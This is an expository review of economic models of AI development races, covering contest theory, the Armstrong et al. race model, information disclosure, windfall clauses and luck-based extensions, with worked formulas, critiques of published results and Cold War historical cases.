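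The same logic applies to investment. If a place in the final required a new data centre at a cost of 0.1, a player that expected to meet an equal there wouldn't build it, even though the prize is ten times the cost, because it would not get to keep any of the prize. If it expected to be alone in the final, it would build the data centre. With abilities that vary between 1 and 2, a place in the final is worth 1/8, which is enough to cover the data centre. If a place requires no investment, the players in each semi-final spend a total of about 0.09 competing for it.

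Players who are weaker on average also have a reason to enter, since they may be stronger in a given match. Konrad and Kovenock show that a knockout tournament favours players with variable abilities. These players expect more from the final, so they fight harder to reach it, and they also do better in the semi-final. Players in the last rounds therefore tend to be more erratic than those in the first. If AI development works anything like this, the developers left at the end of a long race would not be a random sample of those that started it.

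### When better safety brings no return

These papers are about effort, not safety. The example below applies their formulas to safety as an illustration, and Konrad and Kovenock did not prove its result.

Two equally able developers are about to enter an all-pay contest. Winning is worth more to a developer with a safer system, because a winner whose system fails gets nothing. Earlier safety work has made winning worth 0.8 to the leader and 0.6 to the laggard. Losing is worth 0 to both, so enmity is 1. One of them could now do more safety work, which would add 0.1 to the value of its own victory. This work would take place before the contest and wouldn't slow anyone down, so no safety-performance trade-off discourages it.

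When abilities are equal, the player with more at stake earns the difference between the two stakes and the other earns 0, so the leader's expected profit is 0.2 and the laggard's is 0. The table shows how each developer's expected profit, before the cost of the safety work, changes when one or both become safer by 0.1. In the two right-hand columns, the abilities have not yet been set at random to 1 or 2.

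| Who becomes safer | Leader, equal abilities | Laggard, equal abilities | Leader, abilities still to come | Laggard, abilities still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader only | +0.1 | 0 | +0.075 | −0.0125 |
| Laggard only | −0.1 | 0 | −0.0625 | +0.025 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | +0.0125 | +0.0125 |

If abilities are equal and known, the laggard has no reason to invest in safety. Better safety would raise its chance of winning from 37.5% to about 44%, but it would use up the whole gain in competing. The leader gains 0.1 from a safety method it keeps secret and nothing from one it shares with the laggard, so its reason to keep the method secret is as strong as its reason to invest. But sharing the method would make the outcome safer, whoever won.

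If the developers don't yet know who will be more capable, the laggard gets back a quarter of its improvement on average, because one time in four it turns out to be the stronger player and keeps the gain. This return of 0.025 would justify only a very small investment in safety, but it falls to 0 if the developers learn that they are equally capable before the laggard decides whether to invest. Common knowledge of capabilities can therefore reduce investment in safety even if no developer skips precautions to win.

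Two assumptions may make the problem look worse than it is. The first is that a developer gets nothing from a rival's safe victory. If enmity were 0.5, a shared improvement of 0.1 would return 0.05 to each developer, because the loser would also benefit from a safer winner. The second is the all-pay rule, under which luck plays no part in who wins. Under the lottery rule, the laggard would get back about 0.04 of an improvement of its own, and a shared improvement would return about 0.02 to each developer. Hold-up is therefore most severe when the race is highly decisive and the developers are hostile.

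### How general is discouragement?

Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) argue in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, a working paper published in a journal in 2025, that the discouragement effect has no robust basis in single-round contests. The effect is that when players are unequal, the weaker one sees little chance of winning and cuts its effort, and the stronger one then relaxes too. Economists often cite this loss of effort as a reason to level the playing field. Among widely used models, Drugov and Ryvkin found only one, apart from mathematically equivalent versions, in which both players behave this way.

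One difficulty is that two players can be made unequal in several ways. As before, the example uses the lottery rule with a prize of 1, and each player's cost of effort is divided by their ability.

| Abilities | Stronger player's effort | Weaker player's effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| 3 and 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

In both unequal pairs, the stronger player's ability is above 1 and the weaker player's is below 1. Total effort falls in one pair and rises in the other. Drugov and Ryvkin show that in models of this type, total effort depends on a particular kind of average of the two abilities (here the harmonic mean), so a wider gap can raise or lower it. In both cases, the weaker player makes less effort than a player in the level pair, and the stronger player makes more.

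In other models, only the ratio or difference between the players' abilities matters, and a gap has a clearer effect, though it can still raise or lower effort. In one of Drugov and Ryvkin's examples, a player's advantage multiplies the effect of its own effort and reduces the effect of its rival's, and luck is distributed so that the value of a player's extra effort doesn't depend on what the rival does. As the gap grows, the stronger player's effort rises by more than the weaker player's falls.

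The evidence from sport is just as mixed. Drugov and Ryvkin cite studies in which a star's presence made other golfers and chess players perform worse, and studies in which it made sprinters and swimmers perform better.

Other theorists have reached conflicting results. Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler (2022), in *Simple equilibria in general contests*, also find that greater differences between players can increase effort. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, describes a large family of contests with luck in which discouragement and the effects of committing early are both robust. That family includes the usual rank-order tournament and the standard foundations of the lottery rule, so discouragement is not confined to unusual models. Whether it occurs in an AI race depends on what kind of contest the race is, which nobody has measured.

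It is less clear how much of this applies to Konrad and Kovenock's best-of-three match. The proofs in *Hunting for the discouragement effect* cover contests with one round, and the laggard in a long match has another reason to give up, since a win only brings it level. Drugov and Ryvkin accept that many models predict this, but they suspect that it too depends on how the rounds work. They cite Alan Gelder, who found that a player close to defeat may make a last stand if losing carries a penalty beyond missing the prize and players discount the future. Enmity is such a penalty, so a hostile laggard in an AI race might fight hardest when it is about to lose.

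If effort means dropping precautions and only the winner's system can cause a disaster, safety depends on how much the likely winner drops, so total effort may be the wrong measure. Total effort is lower when the players' abilities are 1.5 and 0.5 than when both are 1, but the stronger player, who wins 75% of the time, makes slightly more effort (0.28) than each of two equal players (0.25).

### When an early defeat is good news

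In the models so far, the players know what the prize is worth. AI developers don't, though they may learn something about it from a rival's success. In *Fighting for Lemons*, Beccuti and Möller (2020) study a best-of-three contest under the lottery rule in which the prize is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. Each player gets a good or bad private signal about its value. A bad signal comes only when the prize is worthless, so a player who receives one spends nothing. Players sometimes get a good signal even when the prize is worthless.

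Each player sees who wins a battle but not how much effort the other made. Suppose a player receives a good signal about the prize's value, makes an effort in the first battle and loses. Its rival must also have made an effort, so it must also have received a good signal. The winner learns less, because its rival may have had a bad signal and not competed. The loser is therefore more confident than the winner that the prize is worth having.

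Suppose that a worthless prize produces a bad signal half the time, and that both players have received good signals. The laggard wins the second battle 25% of the time if the signals are public and 32% if they are private, because private signals raise its effort by about a sixth and lower the leader's by about the same proportion. Private signals also make a lead less valuable, so both players put less effort into the first battle. But Beccuti and Möller prove that expected effort over the whole contest is higher with private signals unless the signals reveal everything or nothing. In this example it is about 7% higher.

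In a contest with only one battle, public and private signals produce the same expected effort. In a longer contest, the laggard is encouraged only by what it learns from losing the first battle. Even when this encouragement is strongest, the laggard wins the second battle less than a third of the time.

In Beccuti and Möller's model, the private information is about the prize and both players are equally able throughout, so a laggard that keeps trying does so for a different reason from one that hopes to perform better later. They note that the model works just as well if the players know the value of the prize but not the cost of effort, which is the same for both. That version is closer to AI, where developers have disagreed about how hard the problem is. When a rival reaches a milestone first, the company behind learns that the rival thought the cost low enough to try, and this may persuade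 it to carry on. If the developers had shared their cost estimates at the start, the company would learn from the milestone only that it had fallen behind.

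## The first AI race model, 2013 to 2016: known capabilities and safety

Armstrong and colleagues published their AI race model as a technical report in 2013 and as a journal article in 2016. The earlier example had two developers, but the model allows any number, n. Each developer's capability is equally likely to take any value between 0 and µ, and the developer with the highest capability minus safety is certain to win.

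*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the winner an expected payoff of s and every loser (1 − e)s, where s is the winner's safety and e is enmity. A developer therefore gains e × s by winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival. This gain matters in all three versions of the model, which differ only in what the developers know.

### Nobody knows any capability

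If developers don't know even their own capability, they are all in the same position, so they all choose the same safety level, s. Each of the n developers then has a 1/n chance of winning.

Suppose one of them considers cutting its safety by a small amount, ε. The cut adds ε/µ to its chance of winning, and winning is worth es more than losing, so the benefit is ε × es/µ. The cut also makes its system more likely to fail by ε. That matters only if the developer would have won anyway, so the cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the benefit equals the cost, which gives

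s = µ/(en),

or full safety if µ/(en) is more than 1. With two developers, e = 1 and µ = 2, both take every precaution and there is no risk. If e and µ are both 0.5, safety is 0.5 and the risk is 50%.

### Each developer knows only its own capability

The more capable a developer knows it is, the more precautions it takes. A weak developer has less to lose by dropping precautions, because it will probably lose the race and then its own safety won't matter, while a strong developer is likely to win without dropping any.

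With two developers, one with a capability of x has an x/µ chance of facing a weaker rival, so cutting its safety by ε lowers its expected payoff by ε × x/µ. Suppose each developer's safety is a fixed fraction, a, of its capability. Its performance is then 1 − a times its capability, so the cut lets it overtake any rival that is ahead by less than ε/(1 − a) in capability. This adds ε/((1 − a)µ) to its chance of winning. Winning is worth e times the developer's safety, or eax. Setting the expected gain equal to the loss gives ea/(1 − a) = 1, so a = 1/(1 + e).

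Each developer's safety is therefore x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. With n developers, the divisor is 1 + e(n − 1). The most capable developer always wins, and the more capable of two has an average capability of two thirds of µ. With e = 1 and µ = 2, the winner's safety averages two thirds and the risk is 33%. If e and µ are both 0.5, the risk is 78%.

### Everyone knows every capability

When all capabilities are common knowledge, the result depends on the gap, Δ, between the two most capable developers. Suppose again that A has a capability of 0.8 and B has 0.6. If A's safety is s, B can match A's performance only by lowering its own safety to s − Δ. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to B, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. B is content to lose if

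(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

A therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, the highest level at which B has no reason to overtake it. With Δ = 0.2, that level is 0.2 if e = 1 and 0.4 if e = 0.5. In the second case, B can either win with a safety of 0.2 or let A win with a safety of 0.4 and get half the value. Both options are worth 0.2 to B, so it is indifferent between them.

When the capability gap Δ is at least e, the leader can take every precaution. To win, the laggard would have to lower its safety to 1 − Δ or less, and winning at that level is worth no more to it than the 1 − e it gets when the leader wins safely. If e were 0.5 and B's capability were 0.3 instead of 0.6, B would be willing to let A win.

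When the gap is smaller, B's performance in equilibrium is right behind A's, so A would lose if it took any more precautions. This doesn't hurt B, because only the winner's safety counts. When e is below 1, the model also has equilibria in which A's safety is lower, down to Δ. But in those equilibria B threatens to win a race it would rather lose, and Armstrong and colleagues use the safer solution.

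The overall risk is the average risk across all possible gaps. With two developers, the gap averages a third of µ, and small gaps are more common than large ones. If e and µ are both 0.5, the leader's safety averages one third, so the risk is 67%. If e = 1 and µ = 2, a quarter of races have a gap of more than 1 and are completely safe. The risk averages 56% in the other races and 42% overall.

### Does knowledge make the race more dangerous?

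The formulas give these risks of disaster for two developers:

| Enmity (e) | Capability spread (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the last row, the risk falls from 78% to 67% when private information becomes public, which contradicts the general claim in the paper's abstract that more knowledge means more danger. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in section 3.3 that public information can be safer than private when µ and e are both low. But they repeat the general claim in the conclusion and again in the abstract of the 2016 version, where they add only that the results would need to hold up in more realistic models.

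The exception covers many cases, since by the formulas public information is safer than private whenever µ is no greater than e and e is below 1, however many developers there are. The difference in risk can also be large. If two developers have an enmity of only 0.1 and µ is 0.5, the risk is 70% with private information and 19% with public information.

When capabilities are private, even developers who hardly mind losing run a 70% risk, because a developer that added precautions might lose to a weaker rival, and weaker rivals are less careful. Every developer therefore keeps its safety low. When capabilities are public, the laggard knows that the stronger developer will win, and at low enmity it is willing to let that happen while safety stays fairly high.

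In any particular race, the effect of disclosure on safety depends on the gap between the teams' capabilities. Suppose e = 1, µ = 2 and the leader's capability is 1.6. With private information, the leader's safety is 0.8 whatever the laggard's capability. If everyone then learns that the laggard's capability is 0.4, the leader can raise its safety to 1, but if the laggard's capability is 1.4, the leader's safety falls to 0.2. As long as the leader isn't already taking every precaution, disclosure makes the race safer if the laggard's capability is less than 1/(1 + e) of the leader's. That threshold is half the leader's capability when e = 1 and two thirds when e = 0.5.

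If a leader is capable enough to be fully safe with private information, disclosing capabilities can only make it less safe. Leaders this capable become more common as µ rises. With private information, a disaster requires a winner of low capability, so every developer's capability must be low. But a disaster with public information requires only that the top two be close in capability, which is more likely. At µ = 10 and e = 1, the risk of disaster for two developers is 1.3% when information is private and 9.7% when it is public.

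In this model, the race is always safest when developers have no information at all, and in the first row of the table most of the added risk comes from developers learning their own capabilities. That limits the practical use of the finding, since a company can't easily avoid knowing what it is capable of. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the no-information case as a lower bound, because real states usually have at least some idea of how to build a new technology.

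Armstrong and colleagues would encourage teams to share more of what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low. When capability matters more or enmity is higher, they suggest keeping that knowledge secret, although they note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. They also favour steering research towards approaches in which skimping on safety gains a team little.

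### Lowering enmity by contract

In every version of the model, reducing enmity lowers risk or leaves it unchanged. Bova and colleagues examine one way to reduce enmity, a Windfall Clause, under which developers promise to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. Losing is then less bad for a developer, because some of the winner's profits go to causes that the loser also values.

If the winner gives away a share τ of the prize, the clause multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τf), where f measures how bad the developers consider the donations, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If τ is 0.5 and f is 0.4, enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. With capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the leader's safety would rise from 0.2 to 0.32.

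Developers might sign such a clause before they know who is ahead and regret it later. Bova and colleagues find that this would rarely happen, and that a larger range of clauses is often acceptable once all capabilities are public. Some leaders would still have no reason to join. If the gap is already wide enough for full safety, the clause costs the leader money without making it any safer. Bova and colleagues also repeat a warning from the original proposal for the clause, that the winner might become powerful enough to ignore its promise or obstruct the courts.

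### More developers

When capabilities are public, each extra developer makes a close race more likely. The average gap between the top two developers is µ/(n + 1), so it falls from µ/3 with two developers to µ/6 with five. At e = 1 and µ = 2, the same increase in developers raises the risk from 42% to 67%.

With private information, adding developers can lower the risk. If e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two developers to five lowers it from 3% to 1.3%, because it is less likely that all five are weak. With public information, the same change raises the risk from 10% to 22%. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging groups usually helps. Splitting them would help only in special cases, and only if the new groups could somehow forget each other's capabilities.

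Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors make a race more dangerous. They study artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between safety and speed, which improves its chance of being first. If the industry's total resources stay the same but more firms share them, more of the total goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

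Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm. Firms race anyway. In a summary of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it might as well try to win. The model of Armstrong and colleagues has the same feature, since a disaster is worth 0 to winners and losers alike.

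The critical number also affects whether giving every firm more resources, such as computing power, makes AGI safer or more dangerous. AGI arrives sooner in either case. In a market with few firms, the extra resources can make it safer, because firms can put more work into safety as well as speed. Above the critical number, they make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a concentrated industry.

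The effect of the number of competitors depends on how the danger arises. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. Competition between at least two players creates the danger, but adding more players makes them less reckless. All of them choose the same level of activity, even if some value the prize more than others, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can be equilibria.

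### Fixed capabilities and a single move

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, no team can become more capable. This matters because, by their formula, a laggard that openly raised its capability could end up worse off. Suppose e = 0.5 and capabilities are again 0.8 and 0.6. The leader's safety is 0.4, and the laggard's payoff is half of that, 0.2. If the laggard openly raised its capability to 0.7, the leader would have to cut its safety to 0.2, and the laggard's payoff would fall to 0.1.

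If developers could choose their capabilities openly before the race, the laggard would have no reason to invest unless it could overtake the leader. The leader would have a strong reason to widen its lead, since that would let it be safer. Both responses would make the race safer, though a laggard able to overtake might start a race in capability instead. If the laggard's progress were secret, it could gain from a small improvement because the leader wouldn't react. A model with fixed capabilities omits these effects. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, capability builds up from the speed each firm chooses at every date, and such dynamic models can reach different conclusions about openness.

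The developers also choose their safety levels once, at the same time. In the same example, letting the leader move first would change nothing, since it would still choose 0.4. But if the laggard could go first and publicly commit to full safety, the leader could take every precaution and still win. The leader's payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the laggard's from 0.2 to 0.5.

The commitment would have to be binding, because once the leader was at full safety, the laggard could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8, which would be worth more to it than 0.5. At an enmity of 1, the laggard would get nothing either way, so it would have no reason to commit. UChicago Harris reports a similar result from the 2026 model, in which a firm that convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach leads its rivals to slow down too.

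### The jump at a tie

The remaining assumption is that the best performer always wins, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call a strong one. The 2018 forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, on which Nuño Sempere collaborated, explains why this assumption has such a large effect. In the post's first model, two players with equal resources divide them between capabilities and safety, and whoever spends more on capabilities wins. A player that is just behind can win by moving a tiny amount from safety to capabilities. This makes its system only slightly more dangerous but raises its chance of winning from zero to 100%. The other player has the same incentive, so both keep cutting safety.

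The same jump occurs in the AI race model. Suppose A's performance is 0.3, enmity is 1 and B's capability is 0.6. If B cuts its safety from 0.31 to 0.29, it wins instead of losing, and its payoff rises from 0 to 0.29. If luck played a large part, as it does under the rule of Emery-Xu and colleagues with a decisiveness of 1, the same cut would raise B's chance of winning by only half a percentage point. Its payoff would fall from 0.154 to 0.146, so B would do better to keep its safety at 0.31.

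The post replaces the jump with a chance of winning that changes smoothly, and derives a test for when a player should move resources from safety to capabilities. It should do so only if

(relative fall in the chance of a safe system) / (relative rise in the chance of winning) < relative loss if the rival wins.

The loss on the right depends on how safe the rival is and how much the player dislikes it. Suppose a player values a rival's safe system half as much as its own. If both are equally safe, the loss is 50%, so a cut that makes a safe system 2% less likely is worth making only if it makes winning more than 4% more likely. If the rival is twice as safe, the loss is zero and no cut is worth making.

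According to the post, the model of Armstrong and colleagues is a version of the post's model with a jump, and uncertainty about rivals' capabilities partly smooths out the jump. A commenter thought this better explained why information was dangerous in the 2013 model. The commenter argued that real races mostly lack such jumps, because nobody can be sure who will win and a developer that comes second can still capture a lot of value. If so, letting developers know somewhat more about each other would probably do no harm.

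This explains why close races are so dangerous when capabilities are public, but not the whole pattern. At an enmity of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5, private information smooths out the jump but still produces a higher risk than public information. The jump encourages a laggard to overtake when the gap is small, but knowing the gap also lets the laggard see when it would do better to let the leader win. At low enmity, this second effect can matter more.

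## Races with luck and catching up, 2021 to 2024: when known capabilities lower the risk

In the 2013 model, the developer that is ahead always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of that model but let luck decide part of the race. Luck matters less when the decisiveness, m, is higher. Their 2023 article is about military technology, so the competitors are states. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) applied the same model to AI developers in an earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that no single measure of performance could settle such a race, since progress might come from more computing power or from better algorithms.

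### What a cut in safety buys

Suppose that both capabilities are public and a developer has a chance P of winning. As in the 2013 model, cutting its safety by a small amount ε costs it ε times its chance of winning, or ε × P. The cut raises its chance of winning by about m × P × (1 − P) × ε. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s′, where s is its own safety, s′ is its rival's and e is enmity. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

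s − (1 − e)s′ = 1 / (m × the rival's chance of winning).

If the condition would put safety, s, above 1, the developer takes every precaution. Two equally capable developers each have an even chance of winning, so the condition reduces to s = 2/(em). With enmity e = 1, their safety is 0.2 when m = 10, and they take every precaution when m is 2 or less.

For unequal developers, the condition has no simple solution, but it is easy to solve numerically. The table gives the risk of disaster at an enmity of 1.

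| Decisiveness (m) | No capability gap | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 4% | 9% |
| 5 | 60% | 58% | 37% |
| 10 | 80% | 76% | 43% |
| 20 | 90% | 83% | 41% |
| No luck | 100% | 80% | 30% |

Most of the table shows the two opposing effects that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe. Developers compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, and reduce their safety levels when they learn they are close. With capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and m = 10, the leader's safety level is 0.29, the laggard's is 0.15, and the leader wins 65% of the time. With m = 5, their safety levels rise to 0.48 and 0.34.

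Risk usually rises with decisiveness, but with a gap of 0.2 it is slightly higher at m = 20 than without luck, because a laggard that has dropped nearly all its precautions still wins about a quarter of the time. In simulations with public capabilities, Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly find that risk climbs steeply with m, then declines mildly once m passes about 20.

In the top row, a wide gap is more dangerous than a tie. Two equal competitors take every precaution when m = 2, but a laggard that is 0.7 behind lowers its safety to about 0.72. It will probably lose the race anyway, so it gives up little by building a less safe system. The leader still takes every precaution, but the laggard wins 30% of the time.

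### The crossing at a decisiveness of six

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare information conditions by averaging over all the capabilities the two states might draw. Their main example has a capability spread, µ, of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9.

With no information, both states choose the same safety level,

s = µ / (2e[F(µ) − F(0)]),

or full safety if this exceeds 1. F(x) is the chance that a state with capability x would beat a randomly drawn rival if both took the same precautions. The difference F(µ) − F(0) therefore measures how much capability matters to the result. Without luck it is 1, which gives a safety of 0.8 in the example. At m = 6 it is about 0.84, safety is 0.95 and the risk is only 5%. A state that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak has little idea whether cutting safety will help it.

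With private information, the article's formula for the safety of a state with capability x is

s(x) = ∫F(c)ᵉ dc / F(x)ᵉ,

where the integral runs over all values of c up to x, again with a maximum of 1. Without luck this becomes x/(1 + e), as in the 2013 model.

In the article's figure, public information is riskier than private information when m is above about 6, and less risky when m is below that. Where the two risks are equal, the article's formulas give a risk of 43% or 44%.

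Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the crossing by how fast states restore their precautions as luck becomes more important. When capabilities are public and the race is highly decisive, the two states perform almost equally. A small cut in safety then has a large effect on who wins, but this effect shrinks quickly as decisiveness falls. When capabilities are private, the winner is usually well ahead, so a little luck hardly changes either state's chances and neither has much reason to change its safety level. In both cases, luck also increases the risk by letting reckless laggards win more often. They argue that the restored precautions outweigh this added risk sooner when capabilities are public.

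The article also gives a condition for races without luck. Public information is riskier, it says, if µ is greater than ((e + 1)³ + e²)/(3e). The exponent of 3 appears to be a mistake. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a private-information risk of (1 + e)²/(3µ²) when µ is at least 1 + e, and a public-information risk of e/µ − e²/(3µ²). The second is larger when

µ > ((e + 1)² + e²)/(3e).

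With e = 0.5, the threshold is 1.67 if the exponent is 2 and 2.42 if it is 3. At µ = 2, public information is the riskier condition in the 2013 model, which agrees only with the exponent of 2. (Neither version covers the example in the figure, where µ is less than 1 + e. Without luck, both risks there are about 49.5%.)

### A doubt about the private-information result

The crossing is doubtful, because the formula for private information does not satisfy the model's own equilibrium condition when luck matters. As µ shrinks towards 0, both states have the same capability and know it. Private and public information should then lead to the same safety, which is 2/m at an enmity of 1, but the private-information formula gives about 1.39/m.

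At m = 6, the formula gives a safety of 0.23. If both states chose that level, either could raise its expected payoff from 0.116 to 0.119 by increasing its own safety to 0.30, even though its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 40%. The formula therefore makes states less careful than they would choose to be.

The correct condition averages the gain and loss from cutting safety over every capability the rival might have. Solving it numerically for the article's example gives a risk of about 35% at m = 6 when capabilities are private, compared with 44% when they are public. At m = 3, the risks are about 13% and 18%, respectively. These figures are not in the article. Private information is safer at both values of m, so the article's main example no longer shows a crossing.

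This error doesn't affect the results for public capabilities, so a good deal of luck still makes a close race much safer. Disclosure can also still reduce risk when enmity and the capability spread are low, as it does in the 2013 model. But the example doesn't show that luck lets disclosure reduce risk between hostile rivals. In their forum summary of the work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager caution against relying too much on any one model, including theirs.

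Emery-Xu and colleagues advise favouring disclosure in the early, uncertain stages of research and being more careful about it once the path to the technology is clear. Early disclosure may matter less than this suggests, because when decisiveness is low enough, states take every precaution whether or not they know each other's capabilities. States also have to agree that decisiveness is low. The model treats decisiveness, m, as common knowledge, but Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state might cut back on safety merely because it thinks its rival believes the race to be decisive.

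### When the loser's safety counts

In the models so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. A losing developer may also run dangerous tests, or release a system that can do harm even though a rival's is better. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average, with a weight of γ (between 0.5 and 1) on the winner's safety and 1 − γ on the loser's.

For two equally capable developers with public capabilities, the safety level becomes

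s = 2[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)]/(em).

The part in square brackets is the share of a precaution's benefit that matters to the developer taking it. If the developer wins, the precaution has a weight of γ and protects the developer's own success. If the developer loses, the precaution has a weight of 1 − γ and protects the rival's success, which is worth only 1 − e to the developer. With e = 1 and m = 10, reducing γ from 1 to 0.5 halves safety, from 0.2 to 0.1. With e = 0.5, the same change reduces safety by a quarter, and as e approaches 0 the reduction disappears.

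The article calls this a public-good effect. A public good benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it, so each has a reason to let others pay. The article compares this to air pollution, where countries have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxide emissions. A country that cuts its sulphur emissions keeps more of the benefit for itself.

The loser is also more likely to be the weaker developer, which tends to take fewer precautions, so giving its safety more weight lowers the average level of safety. When enmity is below 1, a weak developer has a reason to be careful even if it expects to lose, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this is not enough to offset the other effects. In their simulations with public capabilities, at decisiveness levels of 5 and 10, risk rises steadily as more weight moves to the loser. They conclude that policymakers should pay more attention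 to the strongest developers in such a race, for instance by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

The weighted average may understate the problem. As it gives more weight to the loser's safety, it gives less to the winner's, but a second dangerous system could add to the risk from the first.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also vary how bad a disaster is for each state. They suggest that autocracies may mind a disaster less than democracies do, and find that a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

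### Four cases from history

The article illustrates the two effects with four Cold War races, one for each combination of a small or large gap and private or public capabilities.

| Case | Gap | Capabilities | Risk taken by the laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space race after Sputnik | Small | Public | High |
| South African nuclear programme | Small | Private | Low |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Large | Public | Low |
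| Race for intercontinental missiles | Large | Private | High |

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, but he then gave it priority, and the United States launched its own four months later. This fits the claim that a visible, narrow gap makes the laggard hurry, but it is weaker evidence about safety. The article mentions a failed American satellite test in December 1957 but doesn't show that engineers dropped precautions to catch up. It also acknowledges that the space race was probably less risky than the others.

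In the month of the Sputnik launch, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. In 1961, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous build-up by credibly sharing its real capabilities.

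The dates weaken this argument. The United States had 40 missiles when it discovered that it was ahead, and more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it had corrected its mistake. The United States also held a false belief, while in the model a state with private information has an accurate idea of how strong its rivals are likely to be. And the missile race was largely a race to build more of an existing weapon, which the article elsewhere distinguishes from a race for a new technology.

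The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is an example of a wide gap in capabilities that was publicly known. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but chose not to. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that racing would have been futile for these countries because everyone could see how far behind they were. They attribute North Korea's decision to go ahead to greater enmity. But treaty members also received civilian nuclear technology, and a country that started a weapons programme risked international retaliation. Either of these could explain the restraint, even if the gap played no role.

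South Africa worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971. It assembled its first in 1979, had six by 1990 and then dismantled them. Secrecy may well have helped it avoid a race, since no rival responded with a programme. It is less clear why this counts as a small gap with a capable leader, because South Africa wasn't close to either superpower in capability and the article doesn't identify another country competing with it.

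Each case is at least consistent with the model, but the authors chose all four to illustrate it and didn't look systematically for races that might contradict it. The cases also have no common measure of risk. In one it is the speed of a launch, in another the number of missiles, and in the other two whether a country started a weapons race.

The atomic bomb is a separate example of changing decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, American and British officials were much more certain that a bomb was possible. Spending rose until the Manhattan Project took up 0.4% of American GDP in 1944. The first test went ahead although some scientists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Greater certainty about the technology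 could explain the change, but so could the war, which the United States entered at the end of 1941.

### A laggard that may catch up

In these single-round models, a laggard can respond to a gap only by changing its safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft from 2022, it can also wait and learn. Two states start with different levels of knowledge about a technology, on a scale from 1 to 3, and each can always see both levels. In each period, a state has some chance of moving up a level. It also decides whether to deploy the technology and, if so, which version.

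A more advanced version is more likely to win the race. The chance of a disaster depends on how close the version is to the limit of the state's knowledge. A state at level 2 can therefore use the basic, level-1 version more safely than a state at level 1 can. At level 3 the technology is completely safe. Each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, −e if it loses the race and 0 if it wins.

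In one of the draft's figures, a state has an 11% chance of causing a disaster when it deploys the most advanced version it can, and a 1% chance when it stays one level below. Each state also has a 1% chance per period of moving up a level. Suppose that an attempt with the basic version ends the race 14% of the time, through victory or disaster. With that version, a laggard at level 1 has an 11% chance of disaster and a 3% chance of winning. If it had caught up with a leader at level 2, the same version would have a 1% chance of disaster and a 13% chance of winning.

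With an enmity of 0.95, the laggard deploys immediately despite the poor odds, because the leader is deploying too and will probably win before the laggard can learn more. The overall risk of disaster is about 41%, compared with 7% if the two states were level. With an enmity of 0.5, the laggard prefers to wait, and the risk is about 7% whether or not there is a gap.

The general result has the same form. For a range of values, a gap is more dangerous than a tie only if the product of enmity and the chance that the basic version ends the race exceeds a threshold. Below that threshold, the laggard holds back until it catches up, and a tie is riskier. If the product is very small, neither state deploys until the technology is safe.

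In the 2013 model, a laggard that is far enough behind can't win, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, even a basic system can win if it works before anyone else's does. A hostile laggard that sees a large gap therefore learns that it can still win but has little time left.

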